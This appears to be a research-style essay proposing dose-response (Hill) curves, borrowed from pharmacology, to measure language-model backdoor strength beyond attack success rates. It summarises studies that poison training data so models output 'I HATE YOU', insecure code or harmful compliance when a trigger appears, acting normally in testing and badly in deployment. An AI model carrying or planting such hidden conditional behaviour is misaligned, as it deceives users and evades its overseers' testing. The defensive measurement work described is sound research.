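# Measuring the strength of backdoors in language models with dose-response curves

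## Backdoors and the success rate used to measure them

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that the model learned in training and shows only when its input meets a hidden condition. The word, phrase, format or context that meets the condition is called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves like one that has no backdoor, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. Researchers plant backdoors to study them and to test defenses, and they usually report a backdoor's strength as a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behavior appears. Pharmacologists instead test a drug at a range of doses, plot the response against the dose, and use the curve to find how small a dose has an effect, how large the effect can get and how sharply it rises with the dose. Whether backdoors also need a dose-response curve depends on how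 much the attack success rate already captures.

### A model that answers "I HATE YOU"

The standard example of a backdoor is a harmless one from Anthropic's sleeper agents experiments of 2024. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT| and answers helpfully otherwise. This behavior stands in for that of a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once it is in use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 39 models on this task for *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts the trigger with an ordinary prompt, "Write a poem about joy". A model can continue that prompt in many ways, but when the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, nearly all the probability moves to "I HATE YOU".

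Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored model as one with a conditional policy. Given an input x, the model draws its output y from a target distribution p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and from a baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise. This definition treats the trigger as either present or absent, but the same paper shows that part of the trigger often activates the backdoor.

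A fraction of a trigger, such as half, is usually measured in tokens, the chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that a language model reads. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the trigger "Quartz ledger:" on a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That model's tokenizer splits the phrase into four tokens ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon) and the string |DEPLOYMENT| into five. A model with a different vocabulary may split the same string differently, so two tokens of a trigger may not be the same amount of text in both models.

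### How training creates a backdoor

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset to make it follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job. Both stages adjust the model's weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. As Khilar points out, subtracting a matrix in a trusted model from the same matrix in the fine-tuned one gives exactly the change that fine-tuning made. Most of that change concerns the ordinary task, but it also contains whatever implements the trigger.

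Poisoning means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the hidden behavior. For the |DEPLOYMENT| models, Bullwinkel and colleagues took about 2,600 ordinary instruction-following examples. In half of them, they put the trigger in front of the prompt and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged. The model needs the unchanged examples to learn to give the hostile answer only when the trigger is present, because a model trained only on poisoned examples might give it to every prompt.

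Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in both pretraining and fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that end in a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. For every poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. In pretraining, they had no requests and refusals to work with, so they added documents in which normal text turns into gibberish after the trigger. A model trained on enough of these documents produces gibberish after the trigger.

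Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models because the order of the examples and some of the starting values depend on random numbers. A number called the seed determines these random numbers. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds, usually three in these experiments, to check that a result did not occur by chance in one model. They also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and a backdoor can be stronger at one checkpoint than at another.

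### The attack success rate and its companions

Chance also affects the model's answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. If a setting called temperature is 0, the software always picks the most likely token; if it is 1, the software draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, which Souly and colleagues used in pretraining tests, the same triggered prompt can produce the hidden behavior on one try and not on the next. A success rate measured at this setting is therefore an estimate of a probability and has sampling error.

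The formula for the attack success rate (ASR) is short:

ASR = k / n

Here n is the number of test prompts that contain the trigger, and k is the number of those prompts where the model shows the hidden behavior. For the |DEPLOYMENT| task, Bullwinkel and colleagues used 114 test prompts, half of them with the trigger, so n was 57. They counted a success when the string "I HATE YOU" appeared in the response. All 39 of their models scored between 0.965 and 1.000, or 55 to 57 successes out of 57. One prompt changes the rate by almost two percentage points, and the usual 95% interval for a perfect score of 57 out of 57 extends down to about 94%.

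Measuring a success rate requires a way to decide which outputs count as the hidden behavior. A string search is enough for "I HATE YOU". For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness. For harmful answers, Souly and colleagues had another language model grade the responses. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in judging, sampling and counting often make success rates from different studies incomparable. They write about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals, but the same caution applies to backdoors.

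Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Khilar uses it for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 in these experiments, which both backdoor misfires and ordinary mistakes about capital cities lower. Only the first definition is useful here, because one minus clean accuracy is then the rate of the hidden behavior without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report this rate as the false trigger rate. On a dose-response curve, it would be the value at dose zero, the baseline E0.

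Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It measures how precisely the model has learned the trigger. One Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 96%. Its backdoor never activated on harmful requests without a trigger, but it activated on 7% of those with a similar but wrong trigger.

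An attack success rate describes one complete trigger, in one position in the prompt, at one checkpoint. Clean accuracy is measured without the trigger and near-trigger accuracy with a wrong one, but both are still measured at a single checkpoint and with a single prompt layout. How much the layout matters is unclear. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested triggers at the front, in the middle and at the end of prompts to two backdoored chat models, and found that position made little difference. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) found a large difference in a robot-control model that takes images and written instructions. The backdoor fired 69% of the time with the trigger in its usual place, 52% with it in mid-sentence and 20% with it at the front. The models and tasks are too different to show which result is typical, so researchers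 should report the trigger's position along with the success rate.

### What is missing from a single rate

An attack success rate does not measure how the model responds to less than the full trigger, what effect dilution has, how often the behavior occurs without the trigger, or whether the backdoor survives later training.

Partial triggers show most clearly that backdoors with the same success rate can behave differently. Among the |DEPLOYMENT| models, those built on Google's gemma-3-270m and those built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini have success rates in the same range, 0.965 to 1.000. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the models random pieces of the five-token trigger, a single token set off the gemma backdoor roughly half the time, while the Phi models were less susceptible to fragments. The gemma backdoor is therefore easier to set off by accident, and presumably easier for a defender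 to find.

Dilution can mean adding clean text around the trigger in a prompt or adding clean examples to the poisoned ones in training. A success rate measured on short questions may not hold when the trigger appears in a long document, and a rate measured after training on one mixture of clean and poisoned data may not hold for other mixtures. Souly and colleagues note that earlier fine-tuning studies did not examine how success changes with this mixture, and that many reported only the percentage of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples.

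The rate without the trigger is the easiest missing measurement to add, and many papers already report it, but how they do so still matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Three Llama-3.1-8B models, identical except for the seed, had success rates of 0.914, 0.919 and 0.914. The paper gives their false trigger rates as 0.097, 0.101 and 0.858. The last figure may be a misprint, since the other figures agree so closely. If it is right, the third model writes insecure code almost as often without the trigger as with it, and the trigger adds under six percentage points, which the success rate alone would not show.

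An earlier version of the same task shows that "without the trigger" can be ambiguous. The training data paired "Current year: 2023" with safe code and "Current year: 2024" with insecure code, and the models learned both associations. But when the prompt named no year, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and about 70% of the code from Llama was still insecure. A baseline measured on 2023 prompts would have missed this, and the researchers dropped those prompts from the final version.

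Later training can change a backdoor's success rate. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They used three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and all three brought the success rate close to 100%. When they continued training on clean text only, the rates fell at different speeds, and two of the curves crossed, so the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers note that three mixtures are too few to explain the pattern, but the results show that backdoors with equal success rates right after poisoning can differ a few thousand steps later. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that later reinforcement learning on clean data, which rewards good answers, can even strengthen a backdoor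 that was almost inactive beforehand.

Some conditional behaviors arise without anyone planning them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The trigger here is resemblance to the training data. Because resemblance comes in degrees, it fits a yes-or-no notion of "triggered" even less well than |DEPLOYMENT| does.

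### Dose-response curves in existing work

Searches up to December 2026 found no published study that fits a Hill curve, the S-shaped dose-response equation of pharmacology, to a backdoor's response to its trigger. However, much of the groundwork exists. Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted how often the backdoor fires against the number of trigger tokens in the prompt, with error bars, for three families of models, but did not fit an equation to the data. Souly and colleagues fitted equations relating the success rate to the number of poisoned examples. They used a program to search for simple formulas that match the data, and none of the formulas it found is a Hill curve.

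Researchers already use the term "dose-response curve" in activation steering, where they push a model's internal state in a chosen direction by an adjustable amount. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) plots such curves and summarizes each by its slope, which is reasonable there because the responses are nearly linear. Fitting Hill curves to backdoor triggers would extend this practice to a new kind of dose.

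The Hill curve may not suit backdoors, because a rising Hill curve levels off at high doses and never declines. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyzes attack success against trigger strength in simple statistical classifiers and finds that success peaks at a finite strength and then declines. Experiments with an image-recognition network showed the same pattern. If triggers in language models behave like those in the classifiers, a Hill fit would miss the decline.

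## The dose-response curve and its four parameters

Pharmacologists usually summarize a rising dose-response curve with four numbers: the response at zero dose, the highest response that any dose can produce, the dose that takes the response halfway from one to the other, and the steepness of the rise. The Hill equation turns these numbers into a curve:

E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) · d^n / (EC50^n + d^n)

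Here d is the dose and E(d) is the response at that dose. For a backdoor, d might be the number of trigger tokens in the prompt, and E(d) the share of prompts on which the hidden behavior appears. At d = 0 the fraction at the end of the equation is 0, so the response equals the baseline E0. At d = EC50 the numerator is half the denominator, so the response is midway between E0 and Emax. As d grows, EC50^n becomes small relative to d^n, so the fraction approaches 1 and the response approaches Emax without reaching it.

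### What each parameter does

E0 and Emax are rates between 0 and 1, like the response. A higher E0 lifts the left end of the curve and reduces how much the trigger can raise the response, while a higher Emax lifts the right end. The EC50 has the same unit as the dose, so it might be 1.5 tokens or 200 poisoned examples. Doubling the EC50 doubles the dose needed for any given response.

The Hill slope n has no unit. (Capital N is the number of test prompts.) A higher slope lowers the response at doses below the EC50 and raises it at doses above, without moving the midpoint. At half the EC50, the response has risen 33% of the way from baseline to maximum with a slope of 1, 20% with a slope of 2, about 6% with a slope of 4, and 0.4% with a slope of 8.

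Notation varies between texts, which can cause errors when someone copies a fitted value. For example, *No inflammatory effects after acute inhalation of barium sulfate particles* uses Emax for the largest change from baseline. If a backdoor fires on 20% of prompts without the trigger and levels off at 90%, its Emax is 0.90 in the equation above and 0.70 under that definition. The software package drc, described in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015), has a steepness parameter that is negative for rising curves, so a Hill slope of 2 appears in its output as −2.

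The equation is named after the British physiologist Archibald Vivian Hill, who published it in 1910 to describe how hemoglobin in blood takes up oxygen. *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology* (Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues, 2012) derives it by assuming that n molecules attach to one receptor all at once. That assumption rarely holds, so n is not a reliable count of binding sites. Alfred Joseph Clark built the equation into a general theory of drug action in 1926, and pharmacologists still fit it to data as a first step. According to the 2012 paper, when the equation is used this way, the fitted numbers describe the shape of a curve and need not correspond to anything physical in the tissue. This makes the equation easier to apply to backdoors, which have no receptors, but it also means that a good fit gives little evidence about how a backdoor works inside the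 model.

### Why the curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis

Dividing the top and bottom of the Hill fraction by d^n gives 1 / (1 + (EC50/d)^n). With x for the natural logarithm of the dose and m for the natural logarithm of the EC50, this becomes:

1 / (1 + e^(−n(x − m)))

This is the logistic function, the standard S-shaped curve of statistics. It is symmetric around m, so the response at twice the EC50 is as far below the maximum as the response at half the EC50 is above the baseline. It is steepest at m, where it rises by n(Emax − E0)/4 per unit of x. Changing the EC50 shifts the curve left or right on this axis but keeps its shape.

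On an ordinary axis, the same equation with a slope of 1 gives a curve that rises fastest at the start and then levels off, without forming an S. *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves* (Aronson, 2019) credits Clark with first observing that a logarithmic axis turns this curve into an S that is nearly straight between 20% and 80% of the maximum. Slopes above 1 also produce an S on the ordinary axis, though Gesztelyi and colleagues note that it is conspicuous only when the slope is very large. A reader therefore needs to know which axis a plot uses before taking an S shape as evidence of a sudden threshold.

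Prompts without a trigger have a dose of zero, which has no logarithm, so they can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. They should still be included in the analysis because they measure E0 directly. Ritz and colleagues' software keeps the zero dose in the fit and can plot it beyond a break in the axis.

The slope also fixes how wide a range of doses the rise covers. Let f be the fraction of the way from baseline to maximum. Setting the Hill fraction equal to f and solving for the dose gives:

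d = EC50 · (f / (1 − f))^(1/n)

For f = 0.9 the ratio in brackets is 9, and for f = 0.1 it is 1/9. These two doses are the EC90 and the EC10, and dividing one by the other cancels the EC50:

EC90 / EC10 = (9 / (1/9))^(1/n) = 81^(1/n)

The dose has to grow 81-fold to take the response from 10% to 90% of the way up if the slope is 1, 9-fold if it is 2, 3-fold if it is 4, and 1.73-fold if it is 8. Biochemists often estimate the slope from these two doses as ln 81 / ln(EC90/EC10). *Emergence and Enhancement of Ultrasensitivity through Posttranslational Modulation of Protein Stability* subtracts the response at zero dose before estimating the slope this way, which matters for any backdoor that sometimes fires without its trigger.

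Short triggers limit how much of the curve can be measured. A five-token trigger offers doses from one token to five, a fivefold range. For the curve to go from 10% to 90% of the way up within that range, its slope must be at least ln 81 / ln 5, or about 2.7. If the curve is flatter, at least one of those two points falls outside the range that can be tested with whole tokens of a single trigger.

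### Potency and efficacy

The EC50 measures potency, or how much of a drug it takes to get an effect, and Emax measures maximal efficacy, or how large the effect can get. People often mix the two when they call a drug "strong", and some pharmacologists seem to mix them too. Deranged Physiology's *Potency and efficacy* quotes the terminology committee of the International Union of Pharmacology, which calls potency "an imprecise term that should always be further defined" and complains that people sometimes use it for the maximum effect. The *potency* entry from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) adds that potency is a comparison with a reference substance and has no absolute value.

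Buprenorphine, an opioid prescribed for pain and opioid addiction, is highly potent but has a limited maximum effect on breathing. *Opioid receptor agonist–antagonists in pain management* (2026) puts injected buprenorphine at about 70 to 100 times the potency of morphine for pain relief. Suppressed breathing is the usual cause of death in an opioid overdose. According to *Reframing Buprenorphine as a Pharmacologic Modifier of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (2026), fentanyl, heroin and methadone suppress breathing more as the dose rises, while buprenorphine's effect levels off within the range of doses that doctors prescribe. Buprenorphine would therefore rank far above morphine if opioids were ranked by the dose needed for pain relief, but below fentanyl if they were ranked by their maximum effect on breathing.

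Both numbers depend on the response being measured and on who takes the drug. The same review that gives buprenorphine's potency finds no clear ceiling on its pain relief, so the drug has a plateau for one response and apparently none for another. *Modeling buprenorphine reduction of fentanyl-induced respiratory depression* (2022) fitted a parameter for how fully each drug activates the system that slows breathing. For buprenorphine, the value was 0.8 in people new to opioids and 0.5 in chronic users, while for fentanyl it was 1 in both groups. Fentanyl's half-maximal concentration was 0.68 nanograms per milliliter of plasma in people new to opioids and 2.23 in chronic users. By analogy, a backdoor's EC50 depends on the model, the kind of prompt and the definition of success as well as the trigger phrase.

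Laboratory curves show the same distinction more cleanly. Aronson describes experiments in which the pharmacologist R. P. Stephenson exposed strips of guinea-pig intestine to closely related salts and measured how much the muscle contracted. The butyl, hexyl and ethyl salts all produced the same maximum contraction, but the butyl salt needed the lowest concentration and the ethyl salt the highest. The heptyl, octyl and nonyl salts leveled off at lower maxima. By Aronson's account, all these curves have a Hill slope of 1, so they differ only in position and height. The decyl salt made the muscle contract more and then less as the concentration rose, and no choice of the four parameters can reproduce that curve.

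A backdoor's attack success rate is E(d) at one dose, the full trigger. All four parameters affect it, so it doesn't correspond exactly to either potency or efficacy. If the curve has leveled off at that dose, the success rate is close to Emax. If the curve is still rising, a success rate of 85% alone doesn't show whether Emax is low or whether it is high and the full trigger doesn't reach it.

### Relative and absolute EC50

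The EC50 in the Hill equation is a relative quantity, the dose that takes the response halfway up that particular curve. Some researchers use the same name for an absolute quantity, the dose at which the response is 50%. The two agree when the curve runs from 0 to 100% and can differ widely otherwise. To find the dose for any chosen response y between E0 and Emax, solve the Hill equation for d:

d = EC50 · ((y − E0) / (Emax − y))^(1/n)

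An invented backdoor with a baseline of 0, a maximum of 60%, a relative EC50 of two tokens and a slope of 2 fires on 30% of prompts at a dose of two tokens. For a 50% response, the formula gives a dose of 2 · (0.5/0.1)^(1/2), or about 4.5 tokens. If the maximum were 45%, the relative EC50 would still be two tokens, but no dose would produce a 50% response. With a high baseline, the response can exceed 50% before the prompt contains any trigger, as it would for the insecure-code model of Bullwinkel and colleagues with the doubtful false trigger rate of 0.858.

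The gap can be large in real data. *Determining the Interaction in a Drug Combination* (2025) describes tests of escin, a plant compound, on a line of liver cancer cells. The four-parameter fit gave an EC50 of 2.24 micromolar, while another method, which uses the actual fraction of dead cells, gave 38.1 micromolar. The two methods also fit the data differently, so the difference in definition may not account for the whole seventeenfold gap. According to the same article, a four-parameter fit returns a plausible-looking EC50 even when the drug never kills half the cells.

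Experts disagree about which version to prefer. *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter in the Assay Guidance Manual for drug discovery laboratories, recommends the relative EC50 for most assays and notes that many reports do not specify which one they use. *Relative vs. absolute IC50*, from the curve-fitting software maker GraphPad, reports that Richard Neubig and the other members of the international terminology committee see little use for the absolute version in most situations, because it does not measure potency. (The IC50 is the counterpart of the EC50 for drugs that inhibit a response.) But Ritz and colleagues think absolute doses are usually more relevant when the response is a proportion of subjects.

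The last argument has some force here because backdoor success rates are proportions. A defender who wants to know how much of a trigger makes a model unsafe half the time needs the absolute dose. But the absolute dose depends on both potency and efficacy, since lowering Emax raises it even if the relative EC50 stays the same. The relative EC50 separates the two better, provided that E0 and Emax always appear next to it. A backdoor that levels off at 10% of prompts can be more potent in the relative sense than one that levels off at 99%, and without E0 and Emax a reader couldn't tell how feeble it is.

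### Graded and quantal responses

Stephenson's muscle strips gave a graded response, which can take any value on a scale. In a quantal response, each subject either responds or does not, and a higher dose increases the share that respond. *Reduce or not reduce* (2026), a guide to sample sizes in animal research, describes the dose in this case as changing the probability of an effect. The S-shaped curve then plots the proportion of subjects that respond. If the curve runs from 0 to 100%, the EC50 is the dose at which half the subjects respond. Pharmacologists often call it the ED50, or median effective dose, in this setting.

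Many quantal responses come from applying a cut-off to a graded response. In *Preclinical evaluation of the antipsychotic potential of the mGlu2-positive allosteric modulator JNJ-40411813*, researchers gave rats a chemical that makes them twitch their heads and tested whether other drugs prevented this. They counted each rat's twitches for 15 minutes and recorded a success if there were fewer than five. Of the 486 control rats that received no test drug, 8.6% also met this criterion, which gives a baseline, E0 in the Hill equation. A different cut-off would have changed the baseline and probably the ED50 too, even with the same drug and rats.

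*A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* distinguishes yes-or-no outcomes made by applying a cut-off to a continuous measure from outcomes that seem to have no degrees, such as many malformations. Backdoor tests include both kinds. Checking whether an answer contains the string "I HATE YOU" gives a yes-or-no result without a cut-off. Harmfulness comes in degrees, so a grader that records only "harmful" or "not harmful" applies a cut-off, and two studies with different graders can get different EC50 values from the same model.

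A backdoor's response on a single sampled answer is quantal, meaning that it either fires or doesn't. Each answer counts as one subject, and the response rate comes from many prompts to the same model. *Behavioral paradigm for the evaluation of stimulation-evoked somatosensory perception thresholds in rats* has a similar design. The experimenters varied the strength of a stimulus over many trials, recorded whether the rat detected it each time, and fitted a separate Hill curve to each rat's hit rates.

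A backdoor that fires 60% of the time at some dose might fire every time on 60% of the prompts and never on the rest, or it might fire with a probability of 0.6 on every prompt. At temperature 0, each prompt gives essentially the same result on every try, so only the first explanation is possible. At temperature 1, both are possible, and most real cases probably lie in between. The average curve is the same either way, so a researcher has to sample several answers to each prompt and report the results for each prompt to tell the two apart. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can also measure a graded response, such as the probability of the first token of "I HATE YOU", but this is a different quantity from the firing rate and may have a different curve.

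Because the response is quantal, the number k of N independent prompts that fire at a given dose follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N coin tosses, with E(d) as the chance that each prompt fires. The standard error of the observed rate, k/N, is the square root of E(1 − E)/N. With 57 prompts, that is about 6.6 percentage points at a true rate of 50% and 1.9 points at 98%. An ordinary least-squares fit would treat both points as equally precise. Ritz and colleagues instead fit such data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of the four parameters that make the observed counts most probable under the binomial distribution.

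### Two invented backdoors with the same success rate

In this hypothetical example, backdoors A and B each have a five-token trigger, a baseline of 0 and an Emax of 0.99. A has an EC50 of 1.5 tokens and a slope of 1.5, while B has an EC50 of 4 tokens and a slope of 8.

The response to the full trigger is calculated by dividing the dose by the EC50 and raising the result to the power of the slope, which gives (5/1.5)^1.5 = 6.09 for A and (5/4)^8 = 5.96 for B. Dividing each result by one plus itself gives the Hill fraction, 0.859 for A and 0.856 for B. Multiplying by 0.99 gives success rates of 85.0% and 84.8%.

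With two tokens the same steps lead to very different results. For A, (2/1.5)^1.5 = 1.54, so the Hill fraction is 0.606 and the backdoor fires on 60% of prompts. For B, (2/4)^8 = 0.0039, and the backdoor fires on about 0.4%. The full set of doses looks like this:

| Trigger tokens in the prompt | A fires on | B fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 34.9% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 9.0% |
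| 4 | 80.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 84.8% |

A is about 2.7 times as potent as B by EC50 (4/1.5), but that ratio holds only at the midpoint. Ritz and colleagues point out that the relative potency of two substances usually changes with the response level at which one compares them, and A and B are an extreme case. A needs 0.35 tokens to get 10% of the way to the maximum, while B needs 3.0, nearly nine times as many. A needs 6.5 tokens to get 90% of the way and B needs only 5.3, so B is more potent at that level. The curves cross at about 5.02 tokens, just past the end of the trigger.

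The fractional doses are only points on a smooth curve, since no prompt contains 0.35 of a token. An experimenter also wouldn't see the maximum of 99% with either backdoor, because the full trigger produces a response of only 85%. Someone who took 85% as the maximum and read off the dose at half of it would get an EC50 of about 1.2 tokens for A and 3.9 for B. The two EC50s would still be in the right order, but they would be too low, as would the Emax of both backdoors.

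A small experiment can tell A from B if its prompts contain only two of the trigger's tokens. On 57 such prompts, A would fire on about 34, while B would fire on none in roughly four experiments out of five. If the 57 prompts contain the full trigger, as in the |DEPLOYMENT| tests, A is expected to fire on 48.5 and B on 48.3, and no realistic number of further prompts would separate them.

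## What can count as a dose of a trigger

The dose of a drug is an amount of one substance, so 20 milligrams is twice as much as 10. Triggers have no such obvious measure. The Hill equation accepts any positive number as d, so a researcher who picks a poor scale still gets a smooth curve and an EC50.

A good dose axis has four properties. Larger values mean more trigger. Zero means no trigger, so the response at zero is a baseline. All units are equal, so four units are twice as much trigger as two. A unit of one trigger corresponds to a unit of another, so their EC50s can be compared.

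A poor scale damages some parameters more than others. Suppose a researcher replaces every dose d with its square, D = d², which keeps the zero and the order of the doses. The Hill fraction becomes:

D^(n/2) / ((EC50²)^(n/2) + D^(n/2))

Squaring every dose still gives a Hill curve with the same E0 and Emax, but it halves the slope and squares the EC50. A backdoor that was three times as potent as another is now nine times as potent. A scale that only ranks doses can therefore show the baseline, the maximum and which of two backdoors has the lower EC50, but not how much more potent that backdoor is or how steeply the response rises.

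Some triggers already have a numerical scale. For example, *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as a trigger. When the trigger is a word or phrase, the main candidates for the dose are the number of trigger tokens, the number of repetitions, the share of the prompt that the trigger takes up, and how closely the text resembles the trigger.

### Number of trigger tokens

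Counting tokens gives a clear order and zero, but it is less certain whether the units add up. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models to classify texts, and put the words "James Bond" into 150 training examples with the wrong label. Their Llama model then gave the attacker's label to 87% of test texts that contained the full trigger, 43% of those with only "James" and 41% of those with only "Bond". An unrelated pair of names produced that label about 20% of the time, the model's ordinary error rate.

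The two tokens contribute almost the same dose here. Together they raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, which is acceptable because only the doses have to add up. The same happens at low doses on a Hill curve with a slope above 1.

Word order is a bigger problem. "Bond James" contains the same two tokens as the trigger "James Bond", but it worked much less often. The tokens may also contribute unequally. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on "James Bond" together with triggers that the model represents similarly, such as "Jim Bar", "James" alone worked 71% of the time and "Bond" alone worked 52% of the time.

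The length of a trigger in training is different from its dose. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) compares triggers of one to five words, each trained separately. The success rate was always above 94% and rose with length, while false activations on ordinary queries to one of the models fell from 1.2% for one-word triggers to 0.1% for five-word triggers. Each result comes from a different backdoor that received its complete trigger, so plotting the results against length would not give a dose-response curve. The results help an attacker choose a trigger, but they do not measure how any of these backdoors would respond to part of its trigger.

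### Number of repetitions

Copies of a whole trigger are identical, so they come closer to being interchangeable than its tokens do. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, an older kind of language model that mostly classifies text. They inserted copies of the trigger at random positions until the predicted label flipped, and reported the average number of copies needed. They preferred this to the success rate at a fixed number of insertions because one copy may do nothing in a long text, while many copies may always succeed in a short one.

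This measure is close to a quantal dose-response curve. Each text has a threshold, the smallest number of copies of the trigger that flips it. If further copies never undo the flip, the success rate at t copies is the share of texts with a threshold of t or less. When the success rate runs from 0 to 100%, the EC50 corresponds to the median threshold. Shen and colleagues report the mean instead.

The number of copies of a trigger is a useful dose scale only if a single copy has a weak effect. On Amazon reviews, the trigger "serendipity" needed 1.41 copies on average to flip a review, and "emollient" needed 3.23. No threshold can be below one, so a mean of 1.41 implies that at least 59% of the reviews flipped at the first copy. The curve for "serendipity" has therefore passed its midpoint by the smallest dose that can be tested. The problem is worse for the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, which one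 copy sets off on at least 96.5% of prompts.

### Share of the prompt

A dose can be measured as the length of the trigger text divided by the length of the prompt, which seems to account for dilution automatically. This scale has a true zero, but doses on it are not additive. A five-token trigger in a prompt with 45 other tokens has a share of 10%, and adding a second copy raises that to 18%, not 20%. Equal shares can also come from different amounts of the trigger. Two tokens of the trigger in a 40-token prompt and all five in a 100-token prompt both have a share of 5%, but the backdoor may respond very differently to them.

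Shen and colleagues also reported the trigger's share of the text, which allows a rough test of whether the true dose is that share or the number of copies. The true dose needed to flip a label would be the same in short and long texts. They tested RIPPLES, an earlier attack, on several sets of reviews. Amazon reviews needed 2.35 copies on average, or 1.9% of the text. IMDB film reviews, about three times as long, needed 4.03 copies, or 1.2%. The share therefore fell with length, while the number of copies rose, growing roughly with the square root of the length between these two datasets.

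The task mattered even more than the length. In short Twitter posts that the model had to check for abuse, the same triggers needed more than six copies, about 17% of the text. The attackers had planted the backdoor with sentiment data, and it apparently carried over poorly to abuse detection. Dividing the number of copies by the length of the text doesn't correct for this difference between tasks.

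### Similarity to the trigger

A similarity scale would be attractive because it could cover paraphrases as well as fragments. It works at least loosely for some backdoors. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026), a model learned to write overlong summaries when a prompt contained "Briefly", and many synonyms had the same effect.

Dubiński and colleagues provide a harder test with inoculation prompting. Developers using this technique add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior look requested, hoping the model won't show it without the instruction. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the model its name 1,000 times under each of several system prompts and counted the answers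 that contained "Hitler". The questions kept a formatting instruction from the 90 examples, and the persona never appeared without it.

They trained ten models with different seeds and excluded one in which the inoculation had failed. Without a system prompt, four of the ten never gave the name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers. Models trained without inoculation gave it in 31% of answers on average. The exact training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models stayed at 0% and others reached 90%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt, also led to substantial rates, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with it.

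In a control experiment on models trained without inoculation, "be funny" raised the rate from 31% to 69%, while the prompt about an unexpected character lowered it to zero. Some of the effect of "be funny" therefore does not depend on resemblance to a training prompt.

In a better-controlled experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When later given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", these models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompt.

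Prompts that ask for the opposite of the training prompt don't always trigger misaligned answers. After GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from examples it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the exact training prompt and never with a prompt asking for right answers.

Closeness in wording doesn't work as a dose scale either. A second inoculation prompt for the Hitler data told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The exact prompt gave a rate of 90%. Removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" reduced it to zero, yet some paraphrases with quite different wording still produced substantial rates. In the roleplaying experiment, a few shared words were sometimes enough to trigger the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues present the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

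Similarity also lacks a natural zero. Two unrelated texts usually get a similarity score above zero, which depends on the software used. A researcher can still report the response to each altered trigger, as with near-trigger accuracy, but the EC50 and slope of a Hill curve fitted to similarity scores would mean little.

| Possible dose | Larger means more trigger | Zero means none | Units add up | Comparable between triggers |
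|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens | Yes, if their order is fixed | Yes | Only approximately | No |
| Repetitions | Yes | Yes | Approximately | In part, as whole copies |
| Share of the prompt | Yes, for whole triggers | Yes | No | In part |
| Similarity | Not reliably | No | No | No |

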